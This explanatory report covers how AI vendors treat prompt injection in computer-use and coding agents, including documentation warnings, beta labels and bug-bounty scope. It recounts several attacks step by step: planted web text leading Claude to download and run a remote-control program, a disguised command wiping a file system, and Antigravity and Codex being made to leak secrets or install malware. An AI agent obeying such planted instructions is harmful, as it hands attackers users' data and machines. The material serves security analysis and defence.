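# How AI vendors treat prompt injection in computer-use agents: accepted risk or vulnerability to be fixed

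## How a hijacked agent runs an attacker's code, and what accepting the risk means

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and often a command line. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one as a public beta in October 2024. OpenAI's Operator, which works inside a web browser, followed a few months later. Developers use these agents to test software, gather information, and work in programs that have only a graphical interface.

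The agents are all vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, a PDF or an email, and the agent follows them. (Researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from hostile instructions that a user types in directly.) If the agent can start programs, planted text can lead to remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Makers of ordinary software consider RCE one of the most serious flaws a product can have, and they normally fix it. Makers of computer-use agents warn of prompt injection in their documentation, but they have fixed some of the cases that researchers reported to them and rejected others.

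### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation as it stood in November 2026, describes a cycle that begins when the developer's application sends Claude the user's request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, and a list of tools. Claude replies by requesting an action, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a given pixel or typing some text. The application carries out the action on a machine that the developer controls and sends back the result, such as the screenshot, which Claude uses to choose its next request. The cycle repeats, with no further input from the user, until Claude replies without requesting a tool or the application reaches its limit on rounds.

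Claude chooses actions, and the application executes them. A developer can therefore add a check before an action runs, which is one reason Anthropic can ask developers to share responsibility for safety. Claude can return several actions in a single reply, and such a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn, so Anthropic advises any application that asks a human to confirm consequential actions to do so before each one. Claude also typically has a command-line tool alongside the mouse and keyboard, so it can often start a program without finding its icon.

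### Why text on a page can act as an order

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) splits the same loop into five steps: perception, context integration, reasoning, action and feedback. Planted text gains influence at context integration, where the agent merges what it has just observed with the user's task, its memory and the session history.

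A language model receives the user's request and the content of the page in the same input, and has to infer from wording and position which sentences to act on. In Anthropic's tool, the application returns each screenshot in a message that has the same role as the user's own request. A label marks the screenshot as a tool result, but it applies to the picture as a whole. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that trusted and untrusted content are entangled within the picture, with nothing to mark which is which. The browser's address bar, the site's own menu and a stranger's forum post are all pixels. Whether a click is harmful also depends on what lies under the cursor, so software that checks only the type of action will let harmful clicks through along with harmless ones.

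Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In a conventional program, text in a document is data, and the program's code determines what happens to it. They argued that when an application feeds retrieved text to a language model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing untrusted text becomes something like executing arbitrary code. Training can improve the model's judgement, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can make it fully reliable.

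The central question in prompt injection is who is entitled to give the agent orders, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) provides a notation for it. Let G_u be the user's task, X_e the external content that the agent consults while doing it, and M_a the part of X_e that the attacker controls. The user has authorised only G_u. An injection succeeds when M_a steers the agent anyway. The attacker needs no access to the conversation and need not be present when the agent runs. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and tries to make a model break its own rules.

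### The October 2024 demonstration

Within days of the release of Claude's computer use, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a web page alone could lead the agent to download and run a program. The program he chose connects to a command-and-control server, from which an attacker can operate the machine remotely. According to *ZombAIs*, on his blog Embrace the Red, Claude ran a command from the page on the first try but would not download the program that way and objected to the untrusted address. A plainer page with a short request in everyday language worked. Claude clicked the link, and the browser saved the file. When Claude could not find the file where it expected, it used a shell command to search for it, changed its permissions so that it could run, and started it. Rehberger's server then showed a new connection, and he could open a command line on the machine.

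On 25 October, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work". Claude decided on its own to search for the file and change its permissions, one turn of the loop after another, although the page mentioned neither step. Greshake and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that an attacker might only need to define a goal.

Rehberger's attack used only normal operations, whereas classic RCE usually depends on a programming error, such as one that lets an attacker corrupt a program's memory. The browser downloaded a file, and the operating system ran a program because the command came from an account with permission to run it. Jones and colleagues describe this as code execution by composition, in which each operation looks innocuous and only the chain does harm. Security engineers have an older name for the underlying fault,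 the "confused deputy", meaning a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into acting for them. Jason Martin of the security firm HiddenLayer applied the term to the same product that week. In *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, Martin (2024) asked the agent to set up software from instructions in a PDF, where he had planted a destructive command. Claude identified the command as dangerous and stopped. After Martin disguised the command, Claude ran it and wiped the test environment's file system.

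Both demonstrations used an early beta, and newer models resist much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, includes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, compared with 7.14% across seven scenarios for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Adding classifiers that look for injections lowered the rate for Opus 5 to 0.25%, but attacks still succeeded in one scenario. Anthropic was testing its own product, under conditions it describes as deliberately generous to the attacker.

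A wider test found no model that was immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run with several AI companies and with British and US government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 8 of the 41 scenarios involved computer use, and the rest involved coding agents and agents that call other tools. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers seldom can, so the rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than a forecast.

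### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

Risk managers group responses to a risk into four types. Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that creates it. Reducing it means making the harm less frequent or less severe. Transferring it means making another party bear it, such as by buying insurance, or making them responsible for guarding against it. Accepting it means deciding to leave it in place, without committing to remove it.

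Anthropic has done all of these with computer use. *Developing a computer use model*, its October 2024 launch post, says the company kept the first version off the internet during training for safety reasons, which avoided the risk for that period. Anthropic then released the product, arguing that it was better to take on risk early and start grappling with safety problems while models were still fairly weak than to add the skill for the first time to a far more dangerous model.

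According to its current documentation, Anthropic reduces the risk by training Claude to resist injections and by running classifiers, separate models that scan screenshots and other tool results for injections. When a classifier flags something, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic transfers risk by asking developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions, inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent. It openly accepts the remaining risk, writing that in some circumstances Claude "follows commands found in content even when they conflict with your ...".

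Transferring risk and accepting it are hard to tell apart here, because both concern the risk that remains after the vendor's defenses. The vendor leaves that risk in the product, and the developer or user bears it. Developers can even ask Anthropic to switch the classifiers off, which makes reducing the risk their decision too. Users bear much of the risk with OpenHands, a coding agent on which Rehberger's 2024 web page worked again after he swapped only the program. "A lot of the risks are assumed by end users," he wrote in Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, because they have to isolate the agent, control its network connections and monitor it.

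A vendor's acceptance of a risk is clearest when it declines a report. In 2026 Forever Security, a security firm, told Anthropic and Microsoft that a local file could read the rest of the disk through the browsers built into Claude Desktop and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Both companies declined the report and pointed to the trust prompt, a dialog in which the user declares a project folder trusted, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). These products are coding and desktop tools, not agents that work from the screen, and the fault was in the browser, not in how a model read planted text. Still, the reports show that a company can train its models to resist attack and warn its customers while also declining a report, so counting only its patches or its warnings would give a poor idea of its position.

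### Broken promise or known property

Security teams call a weakness in a product a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to break a security promise the vendor makes. Whether a weakness qualifies therefore depends largely on how the vendor words its promises. A threat model is the vendor's statement of which attackers and attacks the product should withstand. A security boundary is a separation the vendor promises to enforce, such as the one between a web page and the files on the disk, and a way to cross it counts as a vulnerability. Many vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports, and its scope sets which reports the vendor will accept and pay for.

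If a report counts as a vulnerability, the flaw usually gets a CVE, a public identifier that helps everyone track and patch the same problem, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. If the report falls outside the vendor's threat model, the flaw may get neither, even if the attack can do serious damage.

Whether the 2024 demonstration broke a promise depends on what was promised. It would have broken a promise that the agent would act only on its user's instructions, but Anthropic had made no such promise, and Rehberger noted that the company was open about the risk. If the promise is only that the agent's actions will stay inside an isolated environment, code that runs within that environment doesn't break it. Jones and colleagues, for example, got their own code to run on Operator, but inside the container that enclosed the browser. The promise might instead be that the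 agent will ask the user for confirmation before it does anything sensitive. Jones and colleagues treat this step as a probabilistic signal rather than a hard boundary, because the model itself judges when to ask.

When an agent obeys planted text and runs a stranger's code, the attack has worked. The remaining question is whether the product failed to provide security its maker had promised or behaved in a way its maker had already disclosed.

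People who handle such cases describe prompt injection both as a vulnerability to be fixed and as a limitation of the systems. Jones and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI as vulnerabilities, and the Operator team put mitigations in place. Anthropic's documentation lists prompt injection under the heading "Vulnerabilities", but includes it in a list of the tool's limitations, alongside slow responses and unreliable scrolling. Rehberger calls it a "fundamental design problem" of the whole class of systems.

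A case from October 2026 makes the difference between the two readings clearer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads instruction files that developers leave for it in a project folder. Forever Security found such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, written to make the agent install a malicious package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts in the firm's own tests. Yet TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that there is no bug for the companies to patch. The researchers compared the agent to a browser that displays a phishing page, which is also "working as designed". The comparison fits Codex reading the file better than it fits Codex acting on it. A browser shows the phishing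 page to a person, who can still decide not to act on it, whereas Codex installed the package itself. The researchers acknowledge this difference, adding that defences built around a human break once an agent takes the human's place.

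## Warnings, beta labels and disclaimers in product documentation

A vendor can call an attack a known property of its product only if it has told people about that property. Anthropic warns software developers on the page that explains how to build with computer use, while Google warns users in the setup dialogs for Antigravity, its AI code editor.

A warning in product documentation can tell users about a danger they would otherwise miss. It can also set expectations about how finished the product is, as a "beta" label mainly does, or assign responsibility by telling users which precautions are up to them. A warning may serve one of these purposes well and another badly, and one that assigns responsibility is of little use if nobody can follow it.

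### Anthropic's warning from 2024 to 2026

The earliest version is in Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, the documentation for the October 2024 release. Anthropic called the tool a beta feature whose risks differed from those of a chat interface and grew when the tool was connected to the internet. It suggested four precautions:

- run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine or container, which walls it off from the rest of the computer, and give it minimal privileges
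- avoid giving it sensitive data, such as login details
- limit its internet access to an allowlist, meaning a list of approved domains
- have a human confirm decisions with real consequences and anything that requires consent, such as accepting cookies, making a payment or agreeing to terms of service

The launch documentation already warned that Claude may follow commands found in content, and asked developers to inform end users and obtain their consent. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024), published on launch day, noted that the warning appeared in a big red "Caution" box in both the documentation and the notes to the demo software. Further down the page, Anthropic advised developers to review Claude's actions and logs, and not to use Claude with sensitive user information without human oversight.

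By September 2025, Anthropic had added injection classifiers. When a classifier flagged a screenshot, it steered Claude to ask the user for confirmation before the next action. Developers could opt out, because Anthropic recognised that these checks would not suit some uses, such as those with no human in the loop. The tool was still in beta, and the four precautions had not changed.

Anthropic changed the label in 2026. Its documentation of 23 October lists computer use as generally available on the Claude API and Google Cloud, and as beta on Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. Developers who use the new version of the tool no longer need a beta header, a line in each request that names the beta feature they are opting into. The documentation still includes the four precautions, almost word for word, and the admission that Claude will follow commands found in content.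 That admission also appears in the version of 18 November.

The classifiers now steer Claude to check where a flagged instruction came from, and Anthropic no longer says, as it did in 2025, that Claude will ask the user for confirmation. Claude may still ask, since Anthropic still gives the absence of a human as a reason for opting out of the classifiers, but developers can't count on it.

### What the beta label covered

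Anthropic removed the beta label on two platforms but kept the warning about prompt injection, with the same list of precautions it gave beta testers. This weakens one defence of leaving the flaw in a beta product, which is that users expect problems, the vendor is still working on them, and cautious customers can wait for the finished version. That defence assumes that the vendor will fix the flaw, or reduce it until it needs no special warning, before removing the label.

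Anthropic can reasonably reply that general availability usually promises support and a stable interface, not that any particular risk has gone. In 2024 it also applied the "beta" label to the tool definitions, warning that they might change. Its own tests show that its models have since become much harder to hijack. However, the security section of its documentation gives no success rate for attacks and doesn't specify how resistant the tool had to be before it left beta.

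Differences between platforms also suggest that the beta label has little to do with prompt injection. Claude Opus 5.5 uses a generally available version of the computer-use tool on the Claude API and an older beta version on Bedrock, but Anthropic gives the same security warning for both. The label depends on the tool version and the hosting company.

Calling a product experimental never quite justified leaving prompt injection unfixed. In its 2024 list of limitations, Anthropic wrote that vulnerabilities such as prompt injection "may persist across frontier AI systems", and gave the computer-use beta as one example. That describes a weakness of the whole technology, which a beta period for one product could not be expected to fix. With the label gone, a vendor needs another reason for leaving the risk in place, such as that nobody can remove it or that the user chose to accept it.

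### Antigravity's first-run warning

Google launched Antigravity, a coding agent built on VS Code, on 18 November 2025. It works mainly through files and a command line rather than the screen, although it can hand tasks to a second agent that operates a browser. Its warnings therefore cover a different kind of product from Anthropic's tool, but both products have the same exposure to planted text and the same power to run programs.

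According to *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a report by the security firm PromptArmor, users who open Antigravity for the first time see a warning about data exfiltration, the theft of data from their computer. When they open a project folder, a trust prompt from Google warns that the files' contents may cause the agent to take unsafe actions, and that users could lose data or have it stolen.

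*Forced Descent* (2025), by Mindgard, another security firm, argues that this wording is far too narrow. Mindgard had found that a trusted folder could leave behind code that ran every time the editor started, which the trust prompt does not mention. Google did acknowledge, in a list of known issues for security researchers, that planted text could lead the agent to execute commands, but an ordinary user setting up the editor had no particular reason to read that list.

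During setup, Google also asks users how much freedom the agent should have. At launch it recommended "Agent-assisted development", which it described as a good balance. Under this setting, the agent decided when its plans needed human review and which terminal commands needed approval. Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, compared leaving these decisions to the model to rolling dice. He also found that Antigravity had no approval step for outside tools that the user had connected. A user who clicked "next" throughout setup, as PromptArmor's researchers did, saw a warning about the agent and then let the agent decide when to involve them.

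The terms of service go further than the warnings. Google's additional terms for Antigravity, as reproduced in a Linux package repository, make users "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for judging whether it suits the task and for authorising its access to data and systems. Users must also supervise it if they use it in production environments. Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, which cover an office product, assign responsibility in much the same words, so this may be Google's standard clause for agents rather than a response to Antigravity's faults.

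| Product and date | Release status | Risk admitted to the reader | Precautions asked for | Defaults supplied | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | Beta | Claude may follow commands in content against the user's instructions | Isolated machine, no sensitive data, approved domains, human confirmation | Container in the demo software | The developer, who must also obtain end users' consent |
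| Anthropic's computer use, September 2025 | Beta | Same | Same | Container in the demo; classifiers that steer Claude to ask the user | Same |
| Anthropic's computer use, October 2026 | Generally available on two platforms, beta on three | Same | Same | Container in the demo; classifiers that steer Claude to check where an instruction came from | Same |
| Google's Antigravity, November 2025 | Launched 18 November 2025 | Data theft and data loss | Declare each folder trusted; supervise the agent | Agent decides when to ask; list of approved sites for the browser | The user |

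### Who learns what, and who can act on it

Anthropic explains the attack well to developers but is vaguer about the consequences. It writes that planted text might cause Claude to "make mistakes", a mild description of the remote takeover that Rehberger demonstrated in 2024. The security section comes closest to mentioning remote code execution where it advises using a virtual machine to prevent "direct system attacks". Google similarly warns users about the theft and loss of data but not about an attacker running programs.

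End users of a product built on Claude learn only what its developer tells them. Anthropic asks developers to get users' informed consent but lets them judge which risks are relevant. A developer could claim to have followed this instruction either by explaining prompt injection carefully or by putting a sentence about AI making mistakes above an "I agree" button.

Anthropic and Google also give responsibility to people with very different amounts of control. Developers who use Anthropic's tool control the machine, so they can add a confirmation step, cut off the network or discard the machine afterwards. Anthropic could not do most of this for them. Antigravity's users have less control, because Google wrote the editor, its approval dialogs and its settings, and users can only choose among the settings Google offers. If a setting doesn't do what its name implies, they have no obvious way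 to find out. PromptArmor relied on such a failure when the agent used a terminal command to read a file that a default setting was supposed to block.

Vendors that warn of a weakness in general terms may hear less from researchers about the specific ways attackers can exploit it. PromptArmor, for example, decided not to report its attack to Google privately before publishing it, because Google had already indicated that it knew of the risk.

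### Whether anyone can follow the advice

The advice to isolate the agent is the easiest to follow. Anthropic's demo software runs in a container, and Willison had it working on launch day with a single command. Anthropic assumes that developers have followed this advice. When a request includes the computer-use tool, the API adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) describing Claude's computing environment as sandboxed. This is true only if the developer, who supplies the environment, has isolated it. A container protects the rest of the computer from a hijacked agent, but not the files inside the container or any account the agent has logged in to.

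Withholding login details is harder because much of the software that people want an agent to operate requires a login. Anthropic's 2024 documentation had no advice on logging in. The September 2025 version advised developers who need Claude to log in to put the username and password in the prompt, between special tags, and Anthropic repeated this advice in November 2026. Anthropic adds that prompt injection is more dangerous in applications that require a login, and it refers developers to a separate guide first. Claude can read a password in the prompt, so a successful injection could make Claude type it somewhere else. Developers can limit the damage by giving the agent an account with few rights, but the agent still has that account's password.

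An allowlist suits some of the advertised uses. A company testing its own website can restrict the agent to that site and lose nothing. Gathering information, which Anthropic also suggested in 2024, often means visiting sites nobody listed beforehand. Even for the cat picture, an example in every revision of the documentation, Claude may have to search the web and then visit whichever site hosts one. In September 2025 Anthropic also gave the example of finding flights from San Francisco to somewhere warmer. An allowlist of airlines and booking sites could cover that, but the agent would miss fares listed elsewhere.

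Approved sites can carry an attacker's text too. A commenter discussing PromptArmor's findings on the programmer forum Hacker News argued that a safe list would have to leave out GitHub, Wikipedia and every site that allows comments. That is right if the list is meant to keep strangers' text away from the agent, though a less strict list could still reduce exposure. An allowlist can also let data out. Google shipped Antigravity's browser agent with an allowlist that included a public service where anyone can create an address and record the requests sent to it. PromptArmor used this service to collect the stolen credentials. TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google’s Antigravity into stealing your secrets* (2025) reports that PromptArmor partly blamed permissive default settings for the attack's success.

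Human confirmation conflicts most directly with the products' purpose. Taken literally, Anthropic's advice would require a person to approve every cookie banner. The sample loop in Anthropic's documentation lets Claude take up to ten rounds of actions by default, and the loop has no step for human approval. The example is simplified, and Anthropic tells developers elsewhere on the page where such a check belongs, but developers must write the check themselves and decide which clicks are consequential enough to need it.

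Anthropic expects some customers to run the tool unattended, since it gives this as a reason for switching the classifiers off. An unattended agent can still follow the fourth precaution, which is to have a human confirm consequential decisions, if its task involves none. But a prompt injection can introduce such a decision. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a cat has no reason to expect a decision about installing software, and in an unattended run nobody would be there to refuse it. The developer could have the application block such actions, but that is more demanding than asking a human to confirm them.

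Several programmers in the Hacker News thread said that constant approval requests would defeat the purpose of an agent. One found agents "basically useless" if they had to ask about everything, and another argued that their entire value was in taking several steps between interactions with the user. Replying to a suggestion that coding agents should do without a command line, Willison said that they are far more useful when they can run the code they write, but that an agent able to run arbitrary code can do anything, including read files it is not meant to read. These are only forum comments, but they match how Google sells the product. Its introductory tutorial for Antigravity 2.0 promotes the application as a place to manage several local agents in parallel and run scheduled tasks. PromptArmor had made the same observation about the first version, whose agent manager let users check on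 their agents at leisure. It considered it "extremely implausible" that such users would both review every action and keep sensitive data away from the agent.

The trust prompt gives users even less choice. In ordinary VS Code, a user can decline to trust a folder and still do most work in it. Mindgard found that declining in Antigravity left the agent stuck on a loading message, so the user had to trust the folder or do without the product's main feature. Even the sensible rule of trusting only folders one has written oneself would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, in which the planted text was on a web page that the user had asked the agent to consult.

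Google has since changed its recommended setting. By May 2026 it was "Review-driven development", under which the agent asks for review before it runs terminal commands, according to *Google Antigravity*, an independent guide that draws on Google's tutorial. A stricter "Secure mode" also restricts external access. The default now fits the duty to supervise better, but it causes the interruptions that programmers complained about. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026 Google patched a flaw that had let attackers run code even in Secure mode.

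Vendors can also take some of the precautions themselves. Google's *Antigravity Agent* (2026) describes a version for developers that executes code, manages files and browses the web inside a Linux sandbox on Google's servers. Google provides the isolation, so developers who use this version cannot neglect to set it up, and a hijacked agent starts out on Google's machine instead of the user's. The sandbox cannot protect a password that the developer gives the agent. Anthropic also offers a managed service for agents, but as of November 2026 it did not include computer use, so developers still had to provide and isolate the machine themselves.

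## Bug-bounty rules on prompt injection

A vendor may fix a flaw even if it refuses to pay a bounty for it, and it may pay for a flaw that it can only partly fix. Bounty rules are still usually more specific than the warnings in product documentation, because the vendor's staff have to apply them to real reports.

OpenAI and Google both pay bounties for reports of some prompt injections by third parties. Anthropic's policy is unclear on whether such reports qualify.

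### What Google excludes

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025, covers some prompt-injection attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "rogue actions" and the theft of sensitive data among the flaws that qualify, and Google's own examples of these are prompt injections. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of them: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. However, both the Infosecurity Magazine article and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope.

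The exclusion covers the content of a model's output. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) asks people to report content-based safety concerns through the feedback function in each product, which records the model version and context that Google needs to retrain the model. A user who gets Gemini to produce an offensive answer would therefore report it through that function, while a case in which a stranger's text makes Gemini send the user's email elsewhere belongs in the bounty programme.

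Google had made much the same distinction two years earlier. In October 2023, it began accepting reports of injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account or assets, and of injections into tools whose output is used for decisions that directly affect users (Google, 2023). Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. Staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same bug, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully preventing them may be infeasible.

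Only the first of these reasons separates jailbreaks from injections by third parties. An attacker can reword planted text as easily as a user can reword a jailbreak, and nobody has shown how to block every version of either. Google accepts reports of injections because they harm someone other than the person who wrote them, even though they are just as hard to count and eliminate.

Google pays a base award of up to $20,000 for a single flaw in a flagship product, such as Search, Gemini or Gmail, and multipliers can raise the award to $30,000. By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws of all kinds, probably mostly through one invitation-only event. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists over $400,000 in awards for more than 70 reports at its AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025. In the first year of open submissions, Google had paid just over $50,000 for AI reports,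 and about one in six of the roughly 140 reports led a product team to make a change.

### Paying for a hijack without calling it a vulnerability

OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. OpenAI (2026) listed third-party prompt injection first among the agent risks it would accept reports on. To qualify, the attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI gave its browser and ChatGPT Agent as examples, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the rules also name Operator and the coding agent Codex. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons.

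Issues reported to the safety programme need not meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability, so a researcher can earn a reward for a hijack by showing that it does harm. OpenAI can pay the researcher without conceding that the product has a vulnerability, which would normally lead to a CVE and an expectation that the vendor will fix it.

Google has been more explicit about how such a separation affects repairs. Until October 2025, it handled AI reports through its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, which covered "abuse risks", meaning features that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, Google wrote that a security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent to a feature. Google would often leave such a feature switched on and add protections against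 exploitation at scale.

Prompt injection fits parts of both definitions. Agents are meant to read pages and act on them, so the risk comes with the feature. But Google's examples of abuse are fake reviews on Maps and bulk look-ups of people's contacts, where one instance does little damage and the harm comes from volume. A single successful injection can give an attacker the victim's passwords or control of their computer, and limiting exploitation at scale would not help that victim.

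Neither OpenAI nor Google strictly separates safety or abuse reports from security reports. OpenAI's safety and security teams both review reports and may move them between the two programmes, so OpenAI could still treat an injection as a vulnerability. One Google panel now considers each AI report for both abuse and security rewards and pays the higher amount.

OpenAI also favours reports that come with a remedy. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI pays its top award, $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible issues with clear recommended mitigations. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher can meet that condition by finding a specific channel through which an agent leaks data, since OpenAI could close it, but has less to recommend after showing only that the model can be tricked into following injected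 instructions.

### What the 50% rule leaves out

OpenAI accepts a report of a third-party injection only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Attackers can succeed with much less reliable attacks, because they can try many times.

Let p be the chance that a piece of planted text hijacks an agent on one exposure, meaning one occasion on which an agent reads it. Let n be the number of exposures. If the exposures are independent, the chance that the attack fails every time is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hijack is:

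1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack succeeds with probability p = 8% on each of n = 50 independent exposures, it fails every time with probability 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. The attacker therefore has about a 98.5% chance of hijacking at least one agent, but a report of the attack would not qualify under OpenAI's rule. An attacker could get 50 exposures by emailing the text to 50 people whose agents read their mail.

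| Success rate per exposure | Chance of at least one hijack in 50 exposures | Exposures needed for at least an even chance of a hijack | Test runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 139 | 598 |
| 1% | 39% | 69 | 299 |
| 8% | 98.5% | 9 | 36 |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 1 | 5 |

Assuming independence can exaggerate the risk to any one person. Suppose an attack with an average success rate of 8% always works on 8% of users' set-ups and never on the rest. An agent that reads the text 50 times then has an 8% chance of being hijacked, not the 98.5% that independence implies. An attacker who emails 50 different people can expect about four hijacks in either case (50 × 0.08).

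The rule may exclude fewer serious attacks than this arithmetic suggests, because it applies to the success rate of a particular attack, not a model's average across attacks. The low success rates in the public competition described earlier include many attempts that were unlikely to work. An individual attack can be far more reliable, and the one that Forever Security tested on Codex would easily meet the threshold. A researcher whose attack works 8% of the time can also keep refining it until it qualifies, as a determined attacker would.

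The argument for a threshold is that reports take a lot of work to check. Google's staff explained in 2024 that the same input may not reliably produce the same response, even with the same model and settings. When they fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the fault "just happens about once every hundred times". If an attack works 1% of the time, a reviewer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, compared with five runs if it works half the time (last column of the table). Confirming a fix takes similar effort, because an attack that works 1% of the time will usually fail a few dozen times in a row even without a fix. Google's staff added that a fault may disappear and reappear as the model's training changes.

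A strict cut-off is still an imprecise way to control these costs. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many runs a researcher must do, and small samples are unreliable. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten runs, so it could meet the cut-off by luck.

Google's abuse programme used a sliding scale instead. In March 2025 it offered up to $13,337 for a high-impact flaw with a high probability of exploitation, and $1,337 for one with equal impact but a low probability. Google based "probability" on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice, not on how often the model followed the injected instructions. OpenAI could base a similar scale on success rates, paying less for an attack that works only 8% of the time and requiring the researcher to supply logs of enough runs to establish that rate.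 This would shift much of the testing work to the researcher and still give them a reason to report.

### Antigravity's known-issues list

Google took a much narrower approach with Antigravity. According to Embrace The Red, Google began publishing a list of known issues after researchers started reporting faults in launch week. Willison, discussing PromptArmor's attack, noted that the list included both data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Both were therefore ineligible for rewards, but Google said it was working to fix them.

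Vendors normally refuse to pay for known bugs, and Google's abuse rules contained the same exclusion. Without it, a vendor would pay repeatedly for one discovery. Publishing the list also saves researchers from working on reports that won't earn anything. But a known bug is usually one specific fault, whereas Google had listed two broad outcomes that an attacker can reach in many ways. A researcher who found a new route to the user's passwords could reasonably conclude that Google would treat it as already known.

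Some of the faults also predated Antigravity, which Google had built on code licensed from Windsurf, another AI code editor. Rehberger had reported several of the same weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025. He called them "relatively simple bug fixes". If he was right, the list included ordinary software faults that Google could repair, as well as the general tendency of models to obey planted text.

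Google's terms for reporting code execution depended on the user's settings. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026), a researcher's collection of bug reports, quotes Google's list as inviting a report if the policy that lets the agent run terminal commands automatically is "Off". CyberScoop reports that Google paid for one such case, the Secure mode flaw it patched in February 2026.

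This rule resembles a security boundary. Google promises users who turn automatic execution off, but not those who leave it on, that the agent will ask first. An attack that bypasses this step breaks the promise. But Google weakened this reasoning by recommending at launch that users let the agent decide, so people who followed its advice had the least protection under its bounty rules.

Data theft remained possible well after Google had promised fixes. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026) showed that text hidden in a web page could make Antigravity leak a secret key through the address of an image displayed in its chat, a channel Rehberger had described in November 2025. Odson and Morris write that this kind of theft has become so common in coding agents that vendors have started treating it as expected behaviour. That amounts to accepting the risk, whereas Google had originally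 admitted a defect by calling it a known issue with a fix under way.

### Anthropic's silence on prompt injection

Anthropic moved its vulnerability reports into a bounty programme on HackerOne on 7 May 2026. In the policy it published that day, Anthropic limits the programme to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It excludes issues related to "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and does not mention prompt injection.

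An injection could fall on either side of that line. When planted text makes Claude request a harmful command, the request is a model response, but a program carries it out and does the damage. Under its previous disclosure policy, Anthropic (2026) also excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", which would have covered much research on injection. Dropping that phrase makes the new policy somewhat more open to such reports, though Anthropic has not said that it will accept them.

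Its notes on Claude Code, a coding agent, are clearer. Anthropic welcomes reports of commands that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, but warns that it will probably close many as duplicates because it is working on a more general fix. If the user has allowed Claude Code to edit files without asking, other software on the computer may then run a file that the agent has changed. Anthropic says this is the responsibility of the user who chose the setting and "is not considered to be a vulnerability". As with Antigravity, whether an attack counts as a vulnerability depends partly on the user's settings.

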